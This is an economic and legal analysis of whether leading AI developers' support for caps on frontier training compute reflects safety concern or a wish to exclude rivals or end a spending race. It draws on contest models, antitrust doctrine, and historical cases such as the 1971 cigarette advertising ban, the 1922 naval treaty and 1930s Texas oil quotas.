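Leading developers would gain little from using limits to exclude competitors, because they can already shut out nearly every newcomer by continuing to spend. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and describes universities as essentially unable to use state-of-the-art systems. If the largest training run costs $2 billion today (an illustrative figure) and costs keep growing 3.5-fold each year, the largest run in two years will cost about $24.5 billion.

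If a cap limited growth in training compute to 1.6 times a year and chips kept improving at their recent rate, the largest permitted run would cost only about $2.25 billion after two years. If the same ceiling applied to every developer, an entrant with that much money could train at the frontier. The cap would then lower the barrier to entry, so a leader that wanted to keep competitors out would be better off without it.

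The cost of computing has not kept all newcomers out, however, as the rapid rise of Musk's company showed. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) describes partnerships in which large technology platforms supply capital and computing infrastructure while independent developers build the models. A newcomer with such a partner doesn't need its own data centers. An own-base cap would block this kind of entry, so the leaders have something to gain from one.

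Their cheapest competition comes from abroad, though. Quartz attributes the July letter partly to the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that approached the performance of American models at lower cost. An American cap on training would not bind Moonshot. Sacks said in August that a federal AI regulator would handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He may be right, but this fits poorly with his claim that Anthropic wants regulation as a shelter from competitors, because a domestic cap would hold back Anthropic and leave some of its cheapest rivals free to grow.

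To shelter itself from competition, Anthropic would also need measures against foreign models and against companies that copy its own. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists three measures the company has asked for: tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would hurt followers much more than leaders, which fits the accusation, but they also follow from the security concerns that Amodei gives as his reason. He rejected an outright ban on open-weight models, though a ban would probably have protected Anthropic's sales better than any of the three.

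### Which companies the rules would cover

Amodei answered the charge in an August 2026 post on X, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He cited SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He added that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in an earlier bill, SB 1047. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry.

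A company that wants to burden small rivals would not normally ask for a wider exemption. But an entrant that hopes to compete at the frontier has to cross the threshold eventually, so the rule that applies above it matters more to that entrant than the exemption does.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would control the speed of the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up." Applied to compute, this would mean the same ceiling for every developer, which does not meet Salop and Scheffman's condition.

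A company could still propose this for selfish reasons. It might want to look responsible before selling shares, hope to prevent a harsher law, or expect the proposal to fail. A sentence in a social media post also commits it to little, since it could support something quite different once a bill existed. But anyone who says that Anthropic wants pacing to exclude competitors has to explain why it described the design that excludes them least.

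### Licences and audits keep out different companies

People who make this argument mostly have approval processes and audits in mind. A leading developer could gain from these even if they cost it as much as its rivals. Hviid and Olczak (2016), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, found that in many models of markets with few sellers, a company can profit by raising its rivals' fixed costs even when its own rise by as much or more. In a hypothetical case, an annual audit costs $20 million, and a startup that earns $15 million a year closes. The leader also pays $20 million, but it comes out ahead if the startup's former customers bring it more than that.

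The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic, with its testing proposals, to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic drugs and makes it so expensive that none reach the market. The comparison works best for small developers and publishers of open models. For an entrant spending $2 billion on a training run, a $20 million audit adds 1% to the cost. Audits therefore deter mainly companies that could not have trained at the frontier anyway, and a sensible threshold would exempt them.

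Waiting for approval could do more harm. Sacks predicted long queues of models awaiting tests. An established company can keep selling its last approved model while it waits, but an entrant may have nothing to sell until its model is approved.

Kahn doubts that rules of this kind end competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though large chains probably find its food safety and labor laws easier to follow than small restaurants do. The comparison somewhat favors regulation, because opening a restaurant takes far less capital than training a frontier model. Still, it suggests that compliance costs alone seldom determine how many companies survive.

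A growth cap works in nearly the opposite way from licensing. Complying costs little, since a company mainly has to count its FLOP and let someone check the count. But an own-base cap can shut out a rich entrant that could easily have paid for audits. So even if Anthropic or OpenAI favors licensing, we can infer little about whether it would favor a cap, or which kind.

### What policy experts feared in 2024

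In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who follow the policy process closely what regulatory capture in AI would look like. Wei conducted 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

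Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none at all, whereas Stigler's theory is usually taken to mean that leading companies seek heavy regulation. They mentioned exemptions written for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and rules that shift duties from the developers of a model to the businesses that deploy it. One interviewee described industry efforts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that the law would treat fewer models as advanced. If the companies had wanted heavy rules as a barrier to competitors, they would have had less reason to try to remove their own models from those rules.

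Influence over the policy agenda came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture that seemed to serve the accuser. Their examples included Andreessen and his firm.

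The study is almost three years old and collected experts' opinions rather than observing companies' behavior. The researchers chose the experts partly for convenience and interviewed them about AI policy in general, at a time when no leading developer was talking about pacing the frontier. The study is decent evidence that people close to policymaking saw companies mainly trying to avoid rules, but it can't show what the same companies would do about a growth cap in 2026.

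More recently, Google and OpenAI at first declined to sign the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open-weight models, then added their names over the following weekend. Anthropic has not signed. The two signatures count slightly against the accusation, because a developer that wanted the government to remove its open-weight competitors would not be expected to sign at all. The evidence is weak because a developer that saw no threat in those competitors had little reason to hesitate, and a company may sign under public pressure whatever it wants the government to do.

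### Why a selfish motive would not make a cap bad policy

Whether a growth cap would make AI development safer depends on its terms, how well governments enforce it and how great the danger is, not on what leading developers hope to gain from it. The effect of a Sunday sales ban on drinking likewise doesn't depend on what bootleggers hope to earn. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to an outcome against the public interest. By that definition, a cap that enriched the leading developers and also prevented a catastrophe would not be capture.

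Peltzman takes a similar view of regulation in general, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may benefit the public on balance, even though large drug companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The bank rules Congress passed in 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but they also drove many small banks out of business.

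Stigler's own data show that American states limited the weight of trucks for both public and private reasons. Every state had a limit by the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damaged roads, but they also took business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, where it competed with trains, and 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads hauled freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

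If leading developers would profit from a cap, their warnings about danger are weaker evidence than the same warnings from people with nothing to gain. The developers are also likely to influence the details that decide who profits, such as the base year or the free allocation of permits. And because they would profit from the cap, they might resist removing it long after the danger had passed. An expiry date would force them to argue for renewing it.

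### What one would see if the argument were right

A company's statements of concern don't show whether it wants limits because it fears AI or because it wants to keep competitors out, since it would say much the same things in either case. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate claims that people like Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. Even if he is right, people with sincere concerns can prefer the version of a rule that makes them money.

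Sacks in effect proposed a test of his own when he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. A company that did so alone, at a real disadvantage to itself, would give strong evidence that it was sincere. Refusing would prove very little, because even a company that truly feared AI might expect a less careful rival to take its place. An agreement between companies would avoid that problem but might break antitrust law, which is why Amodei says he wants the government involved.

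The companies' choices about particular rules would be more revealing.

| Choice | If the aim is to keep competitors out | If the concern is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Whose past run sets the limit | Presses for an own-base cap | Accepts a common ceiling, even though followers catch up |
| How permits are first handed out | Insists on free permits based on past use | Accepts an auction |
| A bill that binds only the largest developers | Lobbies against it | Supports it, or at least does not fight it |
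| Exemptions for smaller developers | Tries to narrow them | Leaves them alone unless small models are dangerous |
| What happens after it loses the lead | Switches to whichever design now favors it | Keeps roughly the same position |

A change of leader would be especially good evidence of companies' motives, because it would change who profits from excluding competitors but not how dangerous a given model is. If a company supported limiting each developer's growth from its own current level while it led, then switched to supporting one ceiling for all developers after falling behind, it would be following its profits. Continued support for "a cap" would prove less, because a follower can gain from a common ceiling. No company has yet had to make this choice in public.

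Financial markets could also help test this argument. If investors thought a proposed cap would keep competitors out, news that made the cap more likely should raise the leader's value and lower that of its close rivals. If the leader and its close rivals all gained value, investors would more likely be expecting the cap to save the whole group money, by ending the need to outspend one another, rather than to shut rivals out.

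## A cap as a way out of a costly spending race

A growth cap could raise the leading developers' profits even if it kept nobody out of the market. Each company spends heavily on training partly because its rivals do, so a rule that limited them all at once could save each of them money without changing who is ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be better off if all slowed down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. The July letter from AI company employees, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, makes the same point about competitive pressure.

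### How rivals can all prefer a limit that none would adopt alone

The usual model of such a race comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), he assumed that a competitor's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total spending, and that the losers don't get their money back.

Suppose *n* companies compete for a prize worth *V*. If one company spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, that company's expected profit is

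*V* × (*x*/*X*) − *x*.

(The arithmetic is the same if the companies divide a market in proportion to their spending, instead of one company taking all of it.)

A company will keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. If the companies are identical, *X* is *n* times *x*, and the condition becomes

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

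With four companies and a prize of $1,000 billion, each company spends $187.5 billion. (The dollar figures in these contests are all illustrative.) Its one-in-four chance of winning is worth $250 billion, so it expects a profit of $62.5 billion. Together they spend three quarters of the prize, although each would have the same chance of winning if they all spent a tenth as much. Capping each company's spending at $100 billion leaves their chances unchanged and raises each company's expected profit to $150 billion.

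The table shows why no company would adopt the limit by itself, in billions of dollars.

| Situation | One company's spending | Its expected profit | Expected profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody limits spending | 187.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| It alone stops at 100 | 100 | 50.9 | 95.5 |
| All four stop at 100 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| It breaks a limit of 100 that the others keep | 247.7 | 204.5 | 82.6 |

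A company that holds back alone loses about $12 billion, and its rivals benefit. Once all four have agreed to a limit, any of them can gain a further $55 billion or so by breaking it. A promise to hold back is therefore worth little unless someone can check what the companies spend and punish cheating. A growth cap written into law could provide both.

### When one company expects to win

The four companies in this example all gain because they are identical. If one is well ahead, a common limit can cost that company more than it saves.

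Suppose the leader has better methods, so each dollar it spends counts as much as three dollars from any of the other three companies. In Tullock's model without a cap, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and each follower has a 10% chance. Here is what two different caps would do, again in billions of dollars.

| | No cap | Cap of 150 each | Cap of 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's spending | 210 | 150 | 100 |
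| Each follower's spending | 90 | 131 | 100 |
| Total spending | 480 | 544 | 400 |
| Leader's expected profit | 490 | 383 | 400 |
| Each follower's expected profit | 10 | 24 | 67 |

Both caps hurt the leader and help the followers. The looser cap, set at $150 billion, also raises total spending, because followers who had little hope of winning now have a reason to try.

Che and Gale (1998), studying limits on campaign contributions in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, found the same thing in a harsher contest, where the biggest spender always wins and the losers don't get their money back. Suppose winning is worth $1,000 billion to a leader and $500 billion to a single follower. Without a cap, the leader's expected profit is $500 billion, the follower's is zero, and their combined spending averages $375 billion. If the government caps spending at $240 billion each, both spend the full amount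 and have an equal chance of winning. Total spending rises to $480 billion, the leader's expected profit falls to $260 billion, and the follower's rises to $10 billion. A cap of $100 billion each would reduce total spending, but the leader would still be $100 billion worse off than with no cap.

A wish to save money therefore can't easily explain why a company that expects to win would support the same limit for everyone. Anthropic looked like such a company in September, when it had been profitable for two quarters in a row, according to Karpf. Karpf also notes that OpenAI's Altman and Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's essay. Companies that are behind and hope for a common limit would respond that way, though a favorable response doesn't commit them to anything.

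Suppose a proportional limit instead made every company in the leader example cut its spending by half. The leader would spend $105 billion and each follower $45 billion, and their chances would stay at 70% and 10%. The leader's expected profit would rise from $490 billion to $595 billion, and each follower's from $10 billion to $55 billion, so all four would vote for the rule. This rule resembles an own-base cap, the design that best protects the leader. That design is therefore also the most likely to win the whole industry's support, as long as the followers don't expect to catch up. A follower that was growing quickly, or an entrant with a rich backer, would have much more to lose than the followers in the model.

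### Where the savings can disappear

Tullock's prize has a fixed size, so in his model all the money that companies spend on winning is wasted. But spending on AI also produces better models, which customers will pay more for. If the $100 billion cap in the first example slowed the improvement of models and so shrank the $1,000 billion prize, the companies would be better off with the cap only if the prize stayed above $650 billion. Karpf mentions that Anthropic has been advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion. A company that believes this, and thinks it needs much better models to reach that market, probably sees its training budget as an investment in a larger prize.

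Customers may also see the spending differently from the companies, because some of it goes into products that competition brings them sooner or at lower prices. A cap could raise industry profits partly by making customers wait longer or pay more.

Companies can also compete by spending more on things the cap doesn't cover, such as hiring, data or small experiments. These substitutes reduce the savings from the cap only if they are effective enough. With a cap of $100 billion each, a substitute isn't worth buying if it does less than about 53% as much per dollar as the capped spending. If it does 80% as much, each company spends another $62.5 billion on it, and each company's expected profit falls from $150 billion to $87.5 billion. If it does just as much, the cap saves the companies nothing.

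A cap on the growth of training runs would leave companies with quite good substitutes for larger runs. AI Futures Project warns that a company under a limit on research compute could have an outside firm use the company's models to generate training data and send it back, or could train on records of how customers use the models. A company might also stockpile data before a pause. The project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, with auditors inside the companies to check. Closing each loophole would make the cap more useful to companies that want an end to the race, but also more expensive to enforce.

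A cap can raise the profits of the companies it binds even if one rival is outside it. If three of the four companies stop at $100 billion and the fourth can spend freely, as a Chinese developer might under an American cap, the fourth spends about $248 billion. The three capped companies still expect to make $83 billion each, more than the $62.5 billion they would make with no cap. But the outsider's chance of winning rises from 25% to 45%. The companies might accept that in exchange for the savings, but their government might object.

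New competitors are a bigger problem. Suppose it costs $50 billion to enter the race, before any spending on winning it. Without a cap, a fifth company would expect to make $40 billion from the contest, less than the entry cost, so it stays out. With a spending cap of $100 billion per company, the fifth company would expect to make $100 billion and a sixth $67 billion, so both enter. The original four then expect $67 billion each, hardly more than they made with no cap. A cap saves established companies money for long only if something else, such as a shortage of chips or an own-base rule, keeps newcomers out. Companies that want to end a spending race therefore have some reason to want barriers to entry too, even if excluding competitors was not their first aim.

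### Cigarette advertising after 1971

Congress banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio starting January 2, 1971. Economists often cite the ban as a spending limit that benefited the industry it restricted, because much of the advertising was meant to win smokers from other brands.

The cigarette companies eventually stopped fighting the ban. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee on the industry's behalf that cigarette makers were willing to stop advertising on the air, and he asked for an antitrust exemption so they could do it together. The offer was partly a concession, because the Federal Communications Commission had already proposed a ban. Since 1967 the commission had also required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to broadcast anti-smoking messages, usually for free. Broadcasters, who sold the airtime,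 challenged the ban in court and lost.

The companies saved money at first. Spending on cigarette advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to about $252 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Then the companies put more into magazines, newspapers, billboards and sponsorship. R. J. Reynolds started sponsoring stock-car racing in the year of the ban. By 1975 the industry was spending $491 million, about the same as in 1970 after adjusting for inflation. Qi's *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2013) attributes the recovery partly to companies learning how to use the media still open to them.

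Profits seem to have done better than the advertising figures alone would suggest. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found signs of weaker competition after the ban: profit margins rose, the market shares of established brands became more stable, and new brands had less success. Without television, companies had a harder time telling millions of smokers about a new brand. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the Political System*, found that investors bid up cigarette companies' stock prices in response to the ban.

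These results fit the idea that rivals can profit from a common limit, but also the idea that established companies profit from keeping new products out. A third possibility is that investors cared less about the end of the advertising race than about the loss of most of the anti-smoking messages, which left the air when the advertisements did. Cigarette consumption per adult had fallen every year from 1967 to 1970, and then rose slightly until 1973.

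Comparing AI with cigarettes probably makes a cap look more attractive to companies than it is. Giving up television advertising didn't make cigarettes worse, but an AI company that trains with less compute has a worse model to sell, other things being equal. The closest parallel is that cigarette companies' spending recovered within about four years, because AI companies also have other things to spend money on.

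### Battleships after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited a race more like the one in frontier AI. The competitors were building ever larger and more expensive machines, and each cared about its strength relative to the others. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned battleships they could barely afford. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on the navy. In the US Senate, William Borah proposed that the three countries cut naval construction by half for five years.

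The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battle cruisers. The United States had already spent more than $300 million on 15 of them that were still unfinished. He asked Britain and Japan to make similar sacrifices. The resulting treaty limited total tonnage.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
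|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 | No total limit |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 | No total limit |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 | No total limit |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 | No total limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 | No total limit |

The treaty largely ended the battleship race for a decade. Governments cancelled dozens of ships and built no new ones in the 1920s, apart from a few the treaty allowed. The treaty is better evidence than the cigarette ban that a cap can save rivals money, because the savings came directly from what the treaty limited and because governments gave up ships they had partly paid for.

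Competition soon moved to cruisers. The treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but countries could build as many as they liked. The navies quickly began ordering "treaty cruisers" at or near the weight limit. Britain, the United States and Japan tried to extend the limits to smaller ships at Geneva in 1927 but failed, largely because the British and Americans could not agree on cruisers. They succeeded in London in 1930, eight years after the first treaty. A regulator that capped only the largest training runs might face a similar delay before it could extend the cap to whatever developers competed on next.

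The navies also converted ships they had already started building. The United States finished two battle cruisers as the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted two hulls of its own. Carriers proved more important than battleships in the Pacific war. Companies could similarly repurpose data centers planned for very large training runs, and the new use might not be any safer than the original one.

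Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and knew how far it would compromise. The ratios worked like an own-base cap. They saved everyone money while keeping the order of the fleets roughly as it was, which is why the strongest navies could accept them. But Japan, as the follower, increasingly resented them. It announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

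Governments were better placed than AI companies to make this bargain, because no law stopped them from negotiating with each other. They could also count each other's battleships fairly easily, while training runs are harder to count.

### Why companies need the state

Private companies in the United States would risk breaking the law if they made the same kind of deal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means the companies aren't allowed to justify them. Agreements to restrict output are the classic example.

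Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could be among the agreements that courts condemn automatically, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He quotes the Supreme Court's 1984 decision about the NCAA, which had limited how many college football games its members could televise. The Court said it ordinarily condemns agreements to limit output without further inquiry. It made an exception for the NCAA because a sports league needs some cooperation to exist, but it struck down the limits after examining them.

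A private growth cap would restrict compute, an input, instead of the number of models that companies sell. The companies' lawyers could argue that this difference matters, but the argument would probably be weak, because the companies would adopt the cap to develop less capable models than they otherwise would. A court could see that as a limit on what they offer.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers also have to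 consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

The legal risk also depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which models undergo independent tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, the others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if they all sign a formal one. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor carry a risk somewhere in between, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

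Antitrust law makes the spending race harder to escape. In the contest model, each company gains by breaking a limit that the others keep, so the companies would want firm commitments, checks and penalties. Felstead points out that these features would prove to a court that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be legally safer, but the companies would have little reason to keep to it.

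The companies can, however, ask Congress for a cap together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, competitors may lobby jointly for a law even if they intend to hurt other competitors. In the first case, truckers sued railroads over a publicity campaign for restrictions on heavy trucks, much like the restrictions Stigler studied. The Court sided with the railroads in 1961. Four years later, in a case about large coal companies and the miners' union, it applied the same principle to the lobbying of government officials.

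The protection covers asking the government for a restriction, but not privately imposing one in the meantime. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees, though they were free to campaign for higher pay. By the same reasoning, AI companies could lobby together for a growth cap but could not safely agree to stop large training runs while waiting for Congress to pass one.

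Private standards are not automatically protected either. In 1988 the Court refused this protection to a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a fire safety association's meeting with new members. They voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. Many states turned that code into law, but the association itself was private. An AI industry body that wrote a compute limit and waited for governments to adopt it could also be refused protection.

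A statute would remove most of the difficulty. Felstead writes that if the law required developers to stop at a certain point, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. The same should apply to a growth cap. So even a company with honest motives would have to ask the government for a binding limit, and its request can't by itself show that it wants to form a cartel.

### The search for antitrust permission in 2026

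AI companies have had little official guidance on what they may do together. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) explains that the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, and the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) extended the comment deadline to May 21. According to Felstead, several respondents asked for protection for safety work between AI companies.

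The uncertainty seems to affect even modest cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information to detect rivals copying their models, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those that were already public. Lawfare suggests that they may have feared regulators, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models private.

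In his September essay, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with the government's support where the law prevented this. The idea was not entirely new in Congress. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, as *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a few days after the essay appeared.

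Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off," because they are asking for barriers to protect them from challengers. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The contest model gives his suspicion some support, because an agreement to spend less doesn't stay profitable for long if new competitors can enter. Companies that wanted to save money would therefore have reason to ask for both. But companies that wanted a safe slowdown might ask for both too, since newcomers could otherwise undo it.

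In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California, and AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) mentions the alleged harm to paying subscribers. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

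The plaintiffs will need to show an agreement, and public statements supporting a slowdown are weak evidence of one. Companies can say similar things because they share worries or because a reporter asked them all the same question. Still, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to discourage executives from praising each other's proposals, let alone discussing a number for a compute cap.

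Companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration largely agreed with Ferguson. Critics outside government did too, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

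Antitrust specialists mostly doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts in November whether an agreement to slow the rollout of AI for safety reasons should get special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be enough. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

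A business review letter would be a reasonable way to approve shared tests or incident reports, but a weak basis for a growth cap. It states only what the department intends to do, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, and a later administration could reverse that position. A company deciding whether to cancel a data center would want a more durable assurance.

Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted a waiver or issued guidance for AI pacing by early December 2026. Amodei (2026) has meanwhile turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Companies can lobby together for such a law without an exemption, but they would have to do it in public, where chip suppliers, rivals and customers could lobby against them.

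## When established firms backed limits on output and capacity

Oil companies, cotton mills, rubber planters and chemical manufacturers have all asked governments to limit their own industries' production. These cases give a better idea of when established companies want such a limit than the ban on cigarette advertising does, because a cap on training compute would also limit production, while the advertising ban limited only how companies sold their products. Most of the companies that asked either had more capacity than they could use profitably or had something more profitable to make instead. But others in much the same position refused, and their reasons matter at least as much for AI.

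### Texas oil in the 1930s

American law gave oil to whoever pumped it. Oil flows underground toward a well, so companies sharing a field could each take oil from under their neighbors' land, and each had to pump quickly before the others did the same. Rapid pumping wasted the pressure that pushes oil to the surface. The Federal Oil Conservation Board estimated in the 1920s that companies competing this way recovered 20–25% of a field's oil, while controlled pumping could recover 85–90%. The usual remedy was prorationing, which limited a field's total output and divided it into quotas.

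Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, studied the five largest fields that companies discovered in Oklahoma and Texas between 1926 and 1935. Their model explains why large companies wanted quotas more than small ones did. A company pumps until the price of oil equals what another barrel costs it:

*p* = *C* + *s* × *Q* × *C*′

Here *p* is the price, *C* is the company's average cost per barrel, *s* is its share of the field's output *Q*, and *C*′ is how much one more barrel raises that average cost. If *Q* × *C*′ is 40 cents, a company with half the field's output pays 20 cents more to extract the rest of its oil for each extra barrel it pumps. A company with 1% pays less than half a cent more, so it has almost no reason to slow down. Small companies also got more of their oil from under other people's land, which made them fear limits more.

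The five fields fit this account well. The second column shows how many equal-sized companies would produce the same level of concentration as each field had.

| Field | Equivalent number of companies | Private agreement on output | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Within two months | Full, under the private agreement |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within one month | Good at first, then violations by small newcomers |
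| Hendrick | 10.0 | None | Full, once the state intervened |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None | Full, once the state intervened |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None | Only under military occupation in 1931 and federal rules in 1933 |

Even the Yates companies, whose agreement was working, asked Texas to enforce it, because they feared antitrust prosecution.

Texas issued its first statewide limit, 750,000 barrels a day, in August 1930, according to *History of Proration*. Less than two months later, a prospector struck oil in East Texas, in the largest field yet found. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*, by the summer of 1931 oil was selling for 6 cents a barrel and cost about 80 cents to produce. Some of the large producers called for prorationing. The small operators, led by a newspaper editor named Carl Estes, called the big companies pirates and chartered a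 train to protest at a hearing in Austin. When the state ordered the field to produce no more than 90,000 barrels a day, Estes and a former governor got a court to block the order.

More than 50 companies challenged the East Texas oil quotas in court or broke them between 1931 and 1933. Libecap and Wiggins found that only one of them was among the field's 24 largest companies. Seven of the challengers held a total of 94 acres. They pumped about 500 barrels per acre a day, compared with a field average of 10, mostly by draining oil from neighboring land.

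Yet in August 1931 a meeting of 1,200 producers voted unanimously to ask the governor, Ross Sterling, for martial law. Sterling was a past president of Humble, one of the two largest companies in the field. He sent 1,100 soldiers to shut the wells. A meeting that large must have included many small operators. If the price falls far enough below cost, even companies that expect to lose from a limit may come to want one.

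To make quotas acceptable to small operators, Texas gave each well the same allowance, so a company could raise its share of the field's output by drilling more wells. The allowance was 225 barrels a day in September 1931. Companies drilled about 110 wells a week for the next year and a half, and by December 1932 the state had cut the allowance to 37 barrels to limit total output. A congressional committee later counted 23,000 unnecessary wells, which at $26,000 each cost about $600 million. Some companies fitted $3,500 pumps to wells that flowed by themselves, because state law allowed a high-cost pumping well 40 barrels a day.

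Other companies pumped more than their quotas and sold the excess, known as hot oil. A new law that let the state set limits by market demand helped raise the price of oil from 10 cents to 85 cents. Hot oil and court injunctions then brought the price down to 4 cents by May 1933. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, suspected that oil companies were calling for quotas while buying hot oil cheaply. The field came under control only after the federal government banned interstate shipments of hot oil.

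Prorationing prolonged the life of oil fields. In one comparison that Libecap and Wiggins cite, ten fields discovered before formal regulation were producing an average of 8.6% of their peak output after 15 years, while ten discovered afterward were producing 73.9%, though the fields may have differed in other ways. The large companies gained less than their critics expected. A lawyer for Texas independents told Congress in 1934 that the real purpose of limits was to "protect the invested capital of the great corporate integrated companies," according to The Texas Observer (1959). But *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) found that Texas politics gave high-cost producers the better quotas, which reduced the industry's total profit. The large companies wanted the limits, but had to share the benefits with other producers to keep them.

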